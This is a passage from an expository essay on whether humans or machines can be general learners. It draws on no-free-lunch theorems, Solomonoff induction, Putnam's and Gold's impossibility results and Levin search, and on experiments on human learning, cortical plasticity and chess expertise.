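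Goldblum and colleagues also challenge the idea that each problem needs its own specialist. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on small sets of pictures, and ViT, a larger one, does well on large sets. They combined the two and added a penalty for relying on ViT, so the combination would use the more complex network only when the data justified it. The combination did about as well as the better of the two networks on both small and large sets.

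A system could also choose among specialists automatically. Goldblum and colleagues consider testing 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picking the best. They calculate that, with a probability above 99 per cent, the winner's error rate on further examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate in the test, though their formula puts the gap below 2.4 points. The calculation guarantees that the test result is a fair guide to later performance, but not that any of the models will do well, so it doesn't contradict Wolpert. If the labels were random, all 100 million would get about half the answers wrong in the test, and the winner would do the same on further examples.

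These experiments are good evidence that one learner can work in many fields, but weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because datasets are not a random sample of it. People tend to record things they already find meaningful. A file listing the position of every molecule in a gas would hardly compress at all, and nobody publishes such files as machine-learning datasets. LeCun could accept every result in the paper and still say that people ignore most of the information in the universe. Someone who wants a system to learn the things people care about can agree with him on that.

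### Why past success is not enough

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that past success alone cannot justify a preference for simple rules, because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to that inference too. Suppose a learner has met 100 three-bit functions, all of which followed a simple rule. The next could be any of the 256 possible functions, since all of them are logically consistent with the first 100. If every possible series of functions counts equally, the first 100 provide no information about the next. A learner can therefore learn from experience which bias to use only if it already has a bias about how past problems relate to future ones.

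Evolution faces the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures whose genes make each one compute some function of the numbers from 0 to 18. Every day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with equal shares of every possible function, the survivors would be no better prepared for a new number on day four than their ancestors were for day one. Only one in 19 would return it, because the functions that passed the first three tests are split equally among the 19 possible answers to the fourth.

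Real evolution has done much better than this. Ebtekar and colleagues' explanation is that molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so natural selection started with a bias towards simple functions rather than an even mixture of all possible functions. LeCun attributes human abilities to evolution, and Hassabis marvels at how far those abilities reach beyond hunting and gathering. On this account, both are describing the effects of a bias that selection refined but could not have created from nothing.

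Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute Goldblum and colleagues' results, but they ask what the data's low complexity is measured relative to and why anyone should expect it to continue. Researchers cannot answer the second question by experiment without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

### Solomonoff induction

Ebtekar and colleagues' answer starts from Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI extends to choosing actions. It averages the predictions of every possible program and, like AIXI, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Programs that predict badly lose influence as data come in.

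Suppose only two programs fit the five known outputs in the three-bit example. Rule A's program is three bits long, so its weight is 1/8, and Rule B's is four bits long, so its weight is 1/16. For the input 101, Rule A predicts 1 and Rule B predicts 0, so Solomonoff induction gives 1 a probability of two thirds. If the output turns out to be 1, Rule B is eliminated.

The method can compete with every computable forecaster, and the reason is simple. A forecaster loses one bit if it gave a probability of 1/2 to what then happened, two bits if it gave 1/4, and nothing if it was certain and right. The average always gives the data at least as much probability as any one program does, multiplied by that program's weight. It follows that:

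total loss of the average ≤ total loss of any program + log2(1 / that program's weight)

For a program 500 bits long, the last term is 500. If that program predicts a million digits perfectly, Solomonoff induction loses at most 500 bits over the whole million. This bound holds for any sequence of data, so it does not require the world to be simple.

The guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's result, though it seems to offer the free lunch that he ruled out. Guessing at random is also a short program. If it is ten bits long, Solomonoff induction loses at most ten bits more than random guessing on any sequence. On a million coin tosses, random guessing loses a million bits and Solomonoff induction loses at most 1,000,010. On the sequence that the 500-bit program predicts, Solomonoff induction loses at most 500 bits, while random guessing loses a million. Compared with random guessing, it gains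 an enormous amount on a few sequences, but a tiny loss on each of a vast number of others offsets those gains. If the score counted only right and wrong guesses, Solomonoff induction would still average 50 per cent over all sequences.

Like AIXI, Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and any computable substitute gives up part of the guarantee. Even in theory, the guarantee can be weak when the rival is a specialist. The allowance for a program's length doesn't grow as more data arrives, but it can be very large. If a forecaster of English text comes with ten megabytes of vocabulary and common phrases, the allowance is about 80 million bits. Solomonoff induction might fall that far behind while it learned English from scratch, so the guarantee would be of little use to anyone who wanted to predict a single newspaper article.

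Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the ideal learner access to everything its user already has, such as files, software and the web. They call this its "information vantage point". A program then counts as short if it can fetch most of what it needs. Somebody with an internet connection can obtain the whole of *Hamlet* with a one-line command, even though the text is long. The specialist's ten megabytes would add very little to the program's length if they were available to download.

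They prove that a rival can substantially outpredict this better-informed learner only if the rival's code contains extra information about the data, such as next year's sports results. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information from nothing. The ideal learner may still predict badly, because the data may have no pattern that anyone could find, but then no method that people could obtain would do much better.

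### Objections to simplicity as a standard

Ebtekar and colleagues name four critics of the view that Solomonoff induction is the "gold standard" of prediction: Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg. One major objection, which also applies to Legg and Hutter's score, is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-word instruction for Rule B, Rule B is simpler than Rule A, and the forecast for the input 101 changes from 1 to 0.

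The objection extends beyond the choice between two sensible languages, because for any set of preferences, somebody can design a code that gives the preferred sequences the shortest descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simplicity" then means whatever a person favours. Even Solomonoff's method can start with any preferences among sequences of a given length if its user chooses a language to match them.

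They respond by giving up on absolute simplicity. They argue that a method should be judged by whether it is accessible from the learner's starting point, and that a learner with several languages available can use any of them with little added complexity. This is reasonable for someone choosing a prediction method today, since methods they could never obtain are of no use to them. But it makes the standard relative to the learner's resources. An ideal learner with a library has different biases from one without, much as Hassabis's case is stronger for people with notebooks and computers than for the brain alone. The standard also ignores computing time, which LeCun considers essential.

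### Whether a bias towards structure is a specialization

Every learner that does better than chance has a bias, and every bias is, strictly speaking, a specialization, because it suits some problems at the expense of others. According to Pfister and Jud, the more assumptions about the world a designer builds into an intelligent system, the more efficiently it learns where they hold, but the fewer problems it covers and the greater the risk that the assumptions are wrong. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet calls the universe itself a specialized environment, because its laws of physics make some problems more likely than others.

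But some biases limit a learner much more than others. A preference for short programs makes a learner use a few extra bits on patternless data, where there is nothing to learn anyway. It rules out no pattern that a program can describe, although complicated patterns take longer to learn. Calling this preference a specialization is correct but misleading, because the word normally implies giving up something worthwhile, so it is better to call such a learner general. A convolutional network's assumption about neighbouring pixels is more clearly a specialization, because it makes the network worse at learning some patterns that are quite simple to describe.

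The no-free-lunch theorems therefore leave Hassabis's distinction intact. They rule out universal competence and show that a general learner needs a bias, but they allow that bias to be very broad. They do not show that people have such a broad bias. LeCun's scrambled optic nerve example is a better argument than the theorems that people lack one, because the scrambled signals have a pattern that a two-megabyte list is enough to recover. The theorems give that task the same weight as a function whose shortest description would not fit in the universe.

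## Whether any system can learn everything computable

The no-free-lunch theorems allow for a learner with a very broad bias, but Hassabis makes a stronger claim, that the brain can learn anything computable. Taken literally, this is impossible for any system that a computer could imitate, however much time, memory and data it has. A weaker version is true, but it makes the resources needed for learning matter a great deal, and LeCun's objection is about those resources.

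### Running a program and finding one

A Turing-complete system can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the program itself. The sequence 0110100110010110 shows the difference. Its positions are numbered from 0, and each bit is 1 if the position's number, written in binary, contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows this rule can work out the bit at position 1,000 in under a minute. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, which contains six 1s, so the bit is 0. Someone who has seen only the sixteen bits must first discover the rule, and they may be good at following rules but still fail to find it.

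The phrase "can learn anything computable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that for every computable pattern, some system can learn it. This is true but trivial, because the system could have the right program built in. Legg proved it in a few lines in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Hassabis's claim requires the stronger meaning, that a single architecture can learn every computable pattern.

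### The diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable system can learn everything computable. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to reduce inductive reasoning to a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam also presented the proof in a radio talk as an argument against a "cleverest possible" learning machine, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018).

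For any computable predictor that reads a sequence of bits and guesses the next one, a programmer can write a second program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. The resulting sequence is computable, since a program produces it, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. The table shows this for a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

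| Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence is 101010 and so on, which is simple enough for a small child to continue. The programmer could add a rule that if the last four bits alternate, the next one will too. The improved predictor learns 101010, but it gets every bit wrong in a sequence that repeats 101001 for ever. A rule for repeated blocks would fix that, but the predictor would still fail on some other sequence. Each repair creates a new predictor, and the programmer can write a new opposite for it.

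Extra time, memory or data doesn't help, because the argument puts no limit on time or memory and the predictor is still wrong after a trillion bits. Legg points out that guessing at random doesn't help either. The second program can estimate which bit the predictor assigns a lower probability and output that one, so the predictor does no better than chance.

Carnap thought patterns like Putnam's were too contrived to matter. In one of Putnam's examples, the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam held that ordinary scientific methods could establish such a law, so a formula meant to capture those methods should be able to as well. Hassabis said that brains can learn "anything computable", which includes contrived patterns, so Carnap's reply doesn't help him. It would help if he had claimed only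 that brains can learn the patterns that occur in nature.

The argument doesn't rule out an incomputable system that learns everything computable. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted average of all computable predictors eventually learns every computable pattern, but this average, like Solomonoff induction, is incomputable. Hassabis can't appeal to such a system, since he compares the brain to a Turing machine.

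### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked a similar question about languages, which he treated as sets of strings. A learner receives an endless series of examples and names a language after each one. It succeeds if it eventually names the right language and never changes its answer after that. It doesn't have to be able to tell when this has happened. Gold called this identification in the limit.

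The philosopher Kent Johnson explains in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004) why a learner's success depends on the data. Suppose the learner hears only strings that belong to the language. One possible language contains every string of the letter a, and each of the others contains all such strings up to some maximum length. The teacher presents a, then aa, then aaa, moving to a longer string whenever the learner settles on the current maximum. If the learner decides that there is no maximum, the teacher repeats the same strings forever, and the learner is wrong. If it never decides this, the strings keep getting longer, and it fails on the language with no maximum. Every learner, even one that no computer could run, therefore fails on at least one of the languages.

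The difficulty disappears if the teacher also says which strings do not belong. The learner can then go through a list of programs and choose the earliest one that agrees with all the labels so far. Gold proved that labelled examples are enough to learn the "primitive recursive" languages, roughly those a program can recognize using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Every such program stops, so the learner can check it against the data. He also proved that no computable learner can identify every computable language, even from labelled examples and with unlimited time.

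Gold's theorem would support Hassabis's claim if he replaced "computable" with "primitive recursive". The narrower claim would still cover practically anything anyone would want to compute, because the primitive recursive languages include every language that a program can recognize within 2^(2^n) steps for strings of length n.

But Gold's learner has unlimited time, and a deadline changes the result. Johnson shows that if two languages share enough strings, a teacher can present only the shared ones until the deadline passes, so the learner can't tell the languages apart. He cites an estimate that children learn a language after hearing about 4.3 million sentences. He concludes that Gold's negative results have little bearing on children, because no child has a teacher who is trying to make them fail. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can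 work out every truth of arithmetic but doesn't worry people who use calculators.

Gold found that a learner can identify every language that a program can list, even from unlabeled examples, if a primitive recursive program chooses their order. The learner looks for the program that is generating the examples, and that program also generates the language.

### How complex a powerful learner must be

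No learner can manage every computable sequence. Legg showed that even if a program only has to learn reasonably simple ones, the more it can learn, the longer it has to be.

He first described a predictor that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and uses one whose output matches the sequence so far to predict the next bit. To avoid waiting for programs that never produce another bit, it must be given the number of programs that produce output forever. Storing this number takes about n bits, so the predictor is slightly more than n bits long.

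No predictor with this ability can be much shorter than n bits. The program that outputs the opposite of a predictor's guesses is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse each answer. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, this program would also be shorter than n bits, and the predictor would fail on a sequence it was supposed to learn. Legg assumed unlimited computing power and data, but he notes that the argument also works for measures of complexity that take time and memory into account.

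A short program can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that detects repetition will learn a sequence that repeats the same million random digits, even though those digits have no short description. A program has to be long only if it must learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

Legg's result limits what people can learn, but the limit is so high that it hardly matters. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or a little under 800 megabytes. If a newborn's brain contains no more information than this, then there is some pattern, with a description of roughly that length, that she could never learn from the pattern alone. Hassabis could accept this limit without giving up anything he cares about, though the theorem doesn't show that people come anywhere near it.

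### Levin search and its cost

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that can find a program to solve any problem whose solutions a computer can check. Hutter's guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces the idea with two programs. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and wait at most twice as long as the faster one would have taken. Levin did the same with all programs at once, giving a program of l bits 2^(−l) of the computer's time, so a 20-bit program gets about a millionth.

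If a program of l bits needs t steps to produce and check its answer, Levin search finds a solution in at most 2^l × t steps, as Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. An ordinary computer can run the programs in turn and double the time allowance each round. Chedid (2017) proves in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* that this at most doubles the total number of steps.

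The table gives the time required for a program that takes a million steps to run and check, both for a computer that performs a billion steps a second and for a person who performs one. These times do not include the doubling.

| Task | Steps | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and check the program, once somebody has supplied it | 10^6 | a thousandth of a second | 12 days |
| Find it, if it is 20 bits long | about 10^12 | 17 minutes | 33,000 years |
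| Find it, if it is 50 bits long | about 10^21 | 36,000 years | 36 trillion years |

Fifty bits is about the length of a six-letter word in a text file, so even the longer program is tiny. A supercomputer a billion times faster would find it in 19 minutes, but would need 39 million years to find a 90-bit program.

Computer scientists nevertheless call Levin search optimal, because the factor of 2^l stays the same however large the problem becomes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) acknowledges that this factor "may be huge". Hutter's method removes it. His method takes at most about five times as long as any program that somebody could prove correct and fast, plus a fixed start-up time. If the shortest proof were 1,000 bits long, the start-up time would exceed 10^302 steps by his formula.

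Levin search doesn't contradict Putnam's result, because Levin search needs a way to check its answer. A predictor never gets a final check, since a program that fits every bit so far may be wrong about the next one. But a predictor can learn every pattern within a fixed limit on program length and running time. If the true program has at most 50 bits and never takes more than a million steps to produce its next bit, a learner could predict each bit by majority vote among the programs within those limits that fit the data so far. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so the learner would make no more than 50 mistakes. The sequence that defeats this learner takes far more than a million steps per bit to compute, so it lies outside the limit.

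Fifty mistakes is very few, but at the start the learner must run about 2^51 programs for each guess, which would take the computer in the table some 71,000 years. Time is therefore a much bigger obstacle than data or memory, and the phrase "given enough time" hides most of the difficulty in Hassabis's claim.

LeCun's objection that even people with endless paper are hopelessly inefficient at most computations is stronger when applied to learning. In the table, running a program by hand is inefficient by a factor of a billion, while searching blindly for a 50-bit program is inefficient by a factor of more than 10^15, which doubles with each extra bit. A learner that already knows something relevant can do much better than blind search.

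### What Turing completeness shows about intelligence

Some extremely simple systems are Turing complete. Rule 110, one of the 256 Boolean functions of three bits, updates a row of 0s and 1s by computing each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless all three are 1, and otherwise it becomes 0. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed that this rule can carry out any computation given the right starting row.

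The Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970, is also Turing complete. A live cell on its grid survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. A programmer could arrange the starting cells to run a program that learns to play chess. The intelligence would come from the arrangement, since most other starting positions produce nothing like it under the same rules. Turing completeness therefore can't be sufficient for intelligence, and proofs that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are Turing complete don't by themselves show that transformers are intelligent.

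A brain also does not need to be Turing complete to be intelligent, because without external memory it is only a finite machine. A finite machine cannot check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long formulas, because it has to remember how many are still open and will eventually run out of memory. This limit is remote, since a machine with the storage LeCun attributes to the brain could count up to a number with about 10^15 digits. People lose track of brackets far sooner because they can keep only a few things in mind at once.

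Working on paper removes much of that limit. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper in a few minutes. The person may need to follow only a few rules. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described a universal Turing machine with four states and six symbols, which needs at most 24 rules. Nearly every adult can follow 24 rules, so universality can't explain why some people learn so much more easily than others.

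### Paper, tools and teachers

Hassabis's best reply is that people guide their search by writing down what they find, building tools and learning from one another, each of which makes the next discovery easier. Ray Solomonoff made a similar suggestion for machines in 1985. As Chedid describes it, a machine should store the solutions it finds and build new programs out of references to them. A reference is much shorter than the solution it stands for, and shortening a program exponentially reduces the computation needed to find it.

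Suppose the 50-bit program in the table consists of two 25-bit routines, and a teacher sets one exercise that the first routine solves and another that the second solves. The computer finds each routine in a little over nine hours. If it keeps a library of about 1,000 routines, ten bits are enough to refer to any of them, so the full program is then 20 bits long and takes another 17 minutes to find. The whole search takes less than a day instead of 36,000 years.

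Schmidhuber's solver put this into practice. It sped up its search about a thousandfold by reusing programs it had found for easier tasks. It learned to solve the 30-disc Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution takes more than a billion moves. As in the worked example, much of the credit belongs to whoever chose the easier tasks.

Putnam thought that scientists avoid his argument in much this way. They consider theories as people propose them and always use the earliest one that fits the evidence, so they will eventually accept any true computable theory that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg answers that this method is no better off than Carnap's formulas once it includes a definite source of theories. If a computable process generates the theories, the diagonal argument applies to the scientists and the process together. It also applies to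 all of humanity, with its libraries and computers, if that system is computable.

Outside help can still extend what a learner can do, because Legg's ceiling rises with the information the learner already has. But if teaching includes handing over the finished program, a laptop can "learn" everything computable too. To distinguish people from laptops, Hassabis would have to say how much of the program a learner must find for itself, and how quickly.

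*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post on an AI-safety forum, nevertheless argues that universality marks a sharp threshold between minds. A system either is Turing complete or isn't, and the post treats general intelligence the same way. A general mind can represent any mathematical object, with pen and paper if necessary, and can make plans using concepts it has just formed. For example, someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses could work out from the rules that the centre square is a good move before playing a game. On this view, an animal has to try a new fruit to find out whether it is good.

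The commenter cfoster0 agreed that there is a threshold but thought it very low. A system crosses it by combining memory with a simple controller, as many animals and all ordinary computers do, but crossing it doesn't make useful programs any easier to find. In cfoster0's view, people pulled ahead of other animals because language and culture let them accumulate knowledge. The post's author replied that Turing completeness is only a prerequisite, and that culture would be useless to a mind without a planning method that could handle any new concept.

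The author's strongest evidence is that people have never found a process that seems permanently beyond understanding. LeCun would expect this whether or not people are general, since he thinks they don't notice what they can't conceive of. The author also concedes that people with modern-sized brains spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilizations. The author takes this to mean that a general mind needs time to grow into its abilities, but the slow accumulation of knowledge explains the delay at least as well.

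In Levin's formula, learning time rises smoothly with the length of the program the learner still has to find. The formula has no threshold for learning like the one Turing completeness marks for what a system can run. If two universal machines differ only in that one has background knowledge that makes the program ten bits shorter, the other will take about a thousand times as long to find it.

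## How flexible human learning is in experiments

People bring prior knowledge to any new task, and experiments can show how well they learn when that knowledge no longer applies. Complete failure would be good evidence for LeCun's view that people are specialized, but if they only learn more slowly, Hassabis can reply that his claim assumes they have enough time.

### A video game without familiar objects

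For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a computer game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They made other versions with the same layout, goal and shortest route, but without some of the clues players normally rely on. A different group of 120 people played each version. The researchers told them to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal.

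| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
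| Coloured blocks cover every platform and hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are missing at once | 20 | 40 |

Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what the objects were. Turning the screen on its side, so that objects fell sideways, and reversing the arrow keys each raised the average time to about 3 minutes. In the version with no visual clues, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish that version only by memorizing it.

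These results support LeCun's view because they show that people learn quickly partly by assuming that the world contains distinct objects and that things that look alike behave alike. But people could still finish the game without visual clues, although it took them about 11 times as long.

People also learned far faster than a learning program, even in disguised games. In a smaller game, 40 people needed about 3,000 actions on average to finish, and another 40 needed about 6,500 to finish a disguised version. A program that learned by trial and error needed about 4 million actions for either version, or about 600 times as many as people needed for the disguised one. Some of people's lead came from knowledge the disguise didn't affect, such as that things fall and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could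 hardly finish it, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Knowledge can also mislead people. Another game showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. The 30 people who played it went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. This fits LeCun's view that people don't notice what they are missing, though these players could easily have found the rewards if somebody had suggested looking for them.

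### Simple and complicated categories

People find some made-up categories harder than others, and familiarity can't explain why. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested 215 people on imaginary species of amoeba. The amoebas had three or four features, each with two possible values, such as a large or small nucleus. For each species, people had 10 to 20 seconds to study a screen that showed every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say whether each one belonged to the species.

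Feldman used 41 types of rule. To measure a rule's complexity, he looked for the shortest formula that expressed it with "and", "or" and "not", and counted how many times features appeared in it. This measure is similar to Kolmogorov complexity, but uses formulas instead of programs. The table gives three of the rules.

| An amoeba belongs if its nucleus is | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Large | 1 |
| Large and dark, or small and pale | 4 |
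| Exactly two of large, dark and round, or none of them | 10 |

People made more mistakes as complexity rose. They did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled as the species, although swapping the labels doesn't change the complexity. Together, the two effects explained about half of the variation in scores.

Feldman's experiment is better evidence for Hassabis than for LeCun, because Hassabis's argument requires people to have a bias broad enough to cover many kinds of pattern. People struggle with long rules, but so would any learner that prefers short descriptions, including Solomonoff induction. Feldman concluded that the difficulty reflects mathematical complexity and not a "uniquely human bias".

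That evidence is limited because a rule's complexity depends on the language used to write its formula. The last rule in the table is short in a language with a word for "an even number", yet people find it the hardest of its family. They seem to prefer "and" and "or" to counting odds and evens, which may be a human bias. Feldman's method also didn't always find the shortest formula. He scored one rule at 6, but its shortest formula scores 4. The second rule in the table also scores 4, yet people find it easier.

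The tasks were also tiny, with at most 16 amoebas to sort. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important within its restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of learning. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) extended it a little by testing simple and highly irregular categories that varied along two dimensions. They again found that the length of a category's description affected how easily people learned it.

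### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

Hassabis's claim is about the brain's architecture, which researchers have tested more directly by operating on animals. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound. The developing auditory cortex then received signals from the eye.

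Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined such ferrets as adults. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles as selectively as cells in the visual cortex do, but their arrangement was less orderly. In normal visual cortex, cells that respond to different angles form pinwheels around central points, with about 4.5 of these points per square millimetre, compared with 1.1 in the rewired auditory cortex.

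Sarah Pallas and Laurie von Melchner worked on a further experiment in Sur's laboratory on what the ferrets perceived. According to Georgia State University, the animals could perceive light using their auditory cortex. They responded to it as light and not as sound, and largely stopped doing so when the researchers destroyed the rewired area. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

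This is the closest anyone has come to LeCun's thought experiment about a scrambled optic nerve, but it doesn't test his prediction, because the signals stayed in order. They went to an unusual place, but neighbouring points in the scene still reached neighbouring parts of the cortex. The experiment shows that the auditory cortex can learn to handle sight, but not that it could learn from signals in a random order.

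### Blind readers and the visual cortex

Sadato (2005), in *How the Blind "See" Braille*, reviewed brain scans showing that blind people's visual cortex is active while they read Braille's raised dots with their fingers. In tests of touch, the areas that normally handle later stages of sight responded no matter when people had gone blind. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, responded only in people who had lost their sight before age 16.

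Activity in a brain area doesn't prove that the area is useful. Silson, Gouws and colleagues, in *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, studied a person with very low vision whose visual cortex responded to Braille characters but wasn't needed to tell them apart. There is stronger evidence that the visual cortex is useful for reading by touch in people who went blind early. Magnetic pulses that disrupt it made them worse at identifying characters by touch but had no such effect on sighted people or those who went blind later. *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008) reported that some blind readers felt touches on their fingers during such pulses, while sighted people saw only flashes. Hamilton, Keenan and colleagues (2000), in *Alexia for Braille Following Bilateral Occipital Stroke in an Early Blind Woman*, described a skilled reader, blind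 from birth, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex, though her sense of touch seemed otherwise unchanged.

Sighted adults show similar effects. For *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* (2016), Siuda-Krzywicka, Bola and colleagues scanned 29 sighted adults before and after a nine-month course in reading Braille by touch. After the course, touching Braille words activated a brain area that normally responds to printed words, and disrupting that area made their Braille reading less accurate. They read 6.2 words a minute on average, and some could not read any. Experienced blind readers can read about 7.5 characters a second, or roughly 90 five-letter words a minute, but most have had far more practice.

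### Whether the brain gains new abilities or uses old ones

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that none of this shows a brain area taking on a new function. They say an area counts as reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a typical brain, and affects behaviour as a result. They think the famous cases show existing connections growing stronger.

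In their view, the ferrets needed only a basic ability to detect signals, which the visual and auditory cortex share. That seems too dismissive, since the animals could also tell stripes apart. But Sur's own laboratory had suggested that the two areas perform similar operations whatever the input, which would explain the result without any new computation.

Makin and Krakauer point out that many "visual" areas also respond weakly to sound and touch in sighted people. Blindness seems to strengthen these responses without changing what the areas do. For example, one area responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people and to the feel of hands in blind people. They also doubt the results of the magnetic pulses. Disrupting the visual cortex harmed Braille reading more than disrupting the brain area that handles touch from the reading hand, which is odd if the visual cortex is only helping with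 touch. The pulses can also affect areas they don't target.

The strongest evidence for their view comes from children who were born with dense cataracts and had surgery as late as age 12. They could see some things immediately and even fell for common visual illusions. If touch or hearing had taken over their visual cortex, they should have struggled to use it for sight. Some of them may have had a little sight before surgery, but studies of fish have found that working visual circuits develop even without any activity to shape them.

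The speed of some changes also suggests that the connections already exist. *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains* found that activity in a visual area increased within a week of beginners starting to learn Braille. *Rapid and reversible recruitment of early visual cortex for touch* attributes similar changes to functions that sight normally suppresses, but suggests that new connections might form if the changes last.

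Language is harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept Makin and Krakauer's definition of reorganization as a reasonable strict standard. But they doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain why visual areas in people born blind respond more to sentences with complex grammar and to harder mathematical problems. Makin and Krakauer think other features of these tasks might explain the responses.

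In *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) argue that an infant's cortex can develop different functions depending on experience, within the limits of its connections. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* offers some support from scans of 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In infants and blind adults, the secondary visual areas worked more closely with areas for higher thought than with those for hearing, touch and movement, while the opposite was true in sighted adults. Sight may therefore change the brain's early organization as much as blindness does.

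A person can learn a new skill without any brain area changing its function, so this debate matters less to Hassabis's distinction than it might seem. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved an area for reading. According to *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, the area that recognizes printed words in readers responds to faces in people who can't read. In children learning to read, areas that once responded to pictures of tools or limbs start responding to words. On this account, the area still analyses combinations of visual features as the child learns to read. If Makin and Krakauer are right, each part of the brain is specialized, but a person may still be able to combine the parts in new ways.

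### What chess masters learn

LeCun is right that people are much worse at chess than machines. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any person has achieved. Stockfish, the leading chess program, is rated about 3650 on a widely used list. If the two scales matched, Carlsen could expect about one draw in 40 games and no wins. The scales don't match exactly, because people and programs normally play in separate competitions, but Stockfish is clearly stronger.

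People need far less practice than DeepMind's AlphaZero to play chess well. In 2017, AlphaZero learned the game from the rules alone by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Somebody who played ten games a day for 80 years would play fewer than 300,000. Chollet's measure of intelligence rewards efficient learning, so Carlsen might score higher on it than AlphaZero, although people start with more knowledge and learn from other players.

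In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon studied what chess players learn from practice. They showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. When the positions came from real games and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others.

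The master remembered real positions in groups of related pieces. A castled king, for example, often stands beside a rook and behind three pawns. A master can remember these five pieces as one familiar pattern, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately.

Chase and Simon's experiment included only one master, so it could easily have missed a small advantage for masters on random positions. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed about a dozen similar experiments and found such an advantage. The strongest players placed about five or six pieces from random positions, and the weakest placed two or three. Gobet and Simon attributed the difference to masters knowing more patterns, a few of which appear by chance even in random positions.

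Chess skill is specialized because it depends on knowing the kinds of position that occur in games. It also seems to help little with anything else. When Giovanni Sala and Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons in schools, they found no good evidence that the lessons themselves improved pupils' mathematics or reading.

People aren't born with the patterns that chess masters learn, and a child who becomes a master could have spent the same years learning music or Finnish. LeCun's argument describes trained experts better than the brains they started with. Results from random chess positions are also weak evidence against generality, because those positions have little structure for any learner to use.

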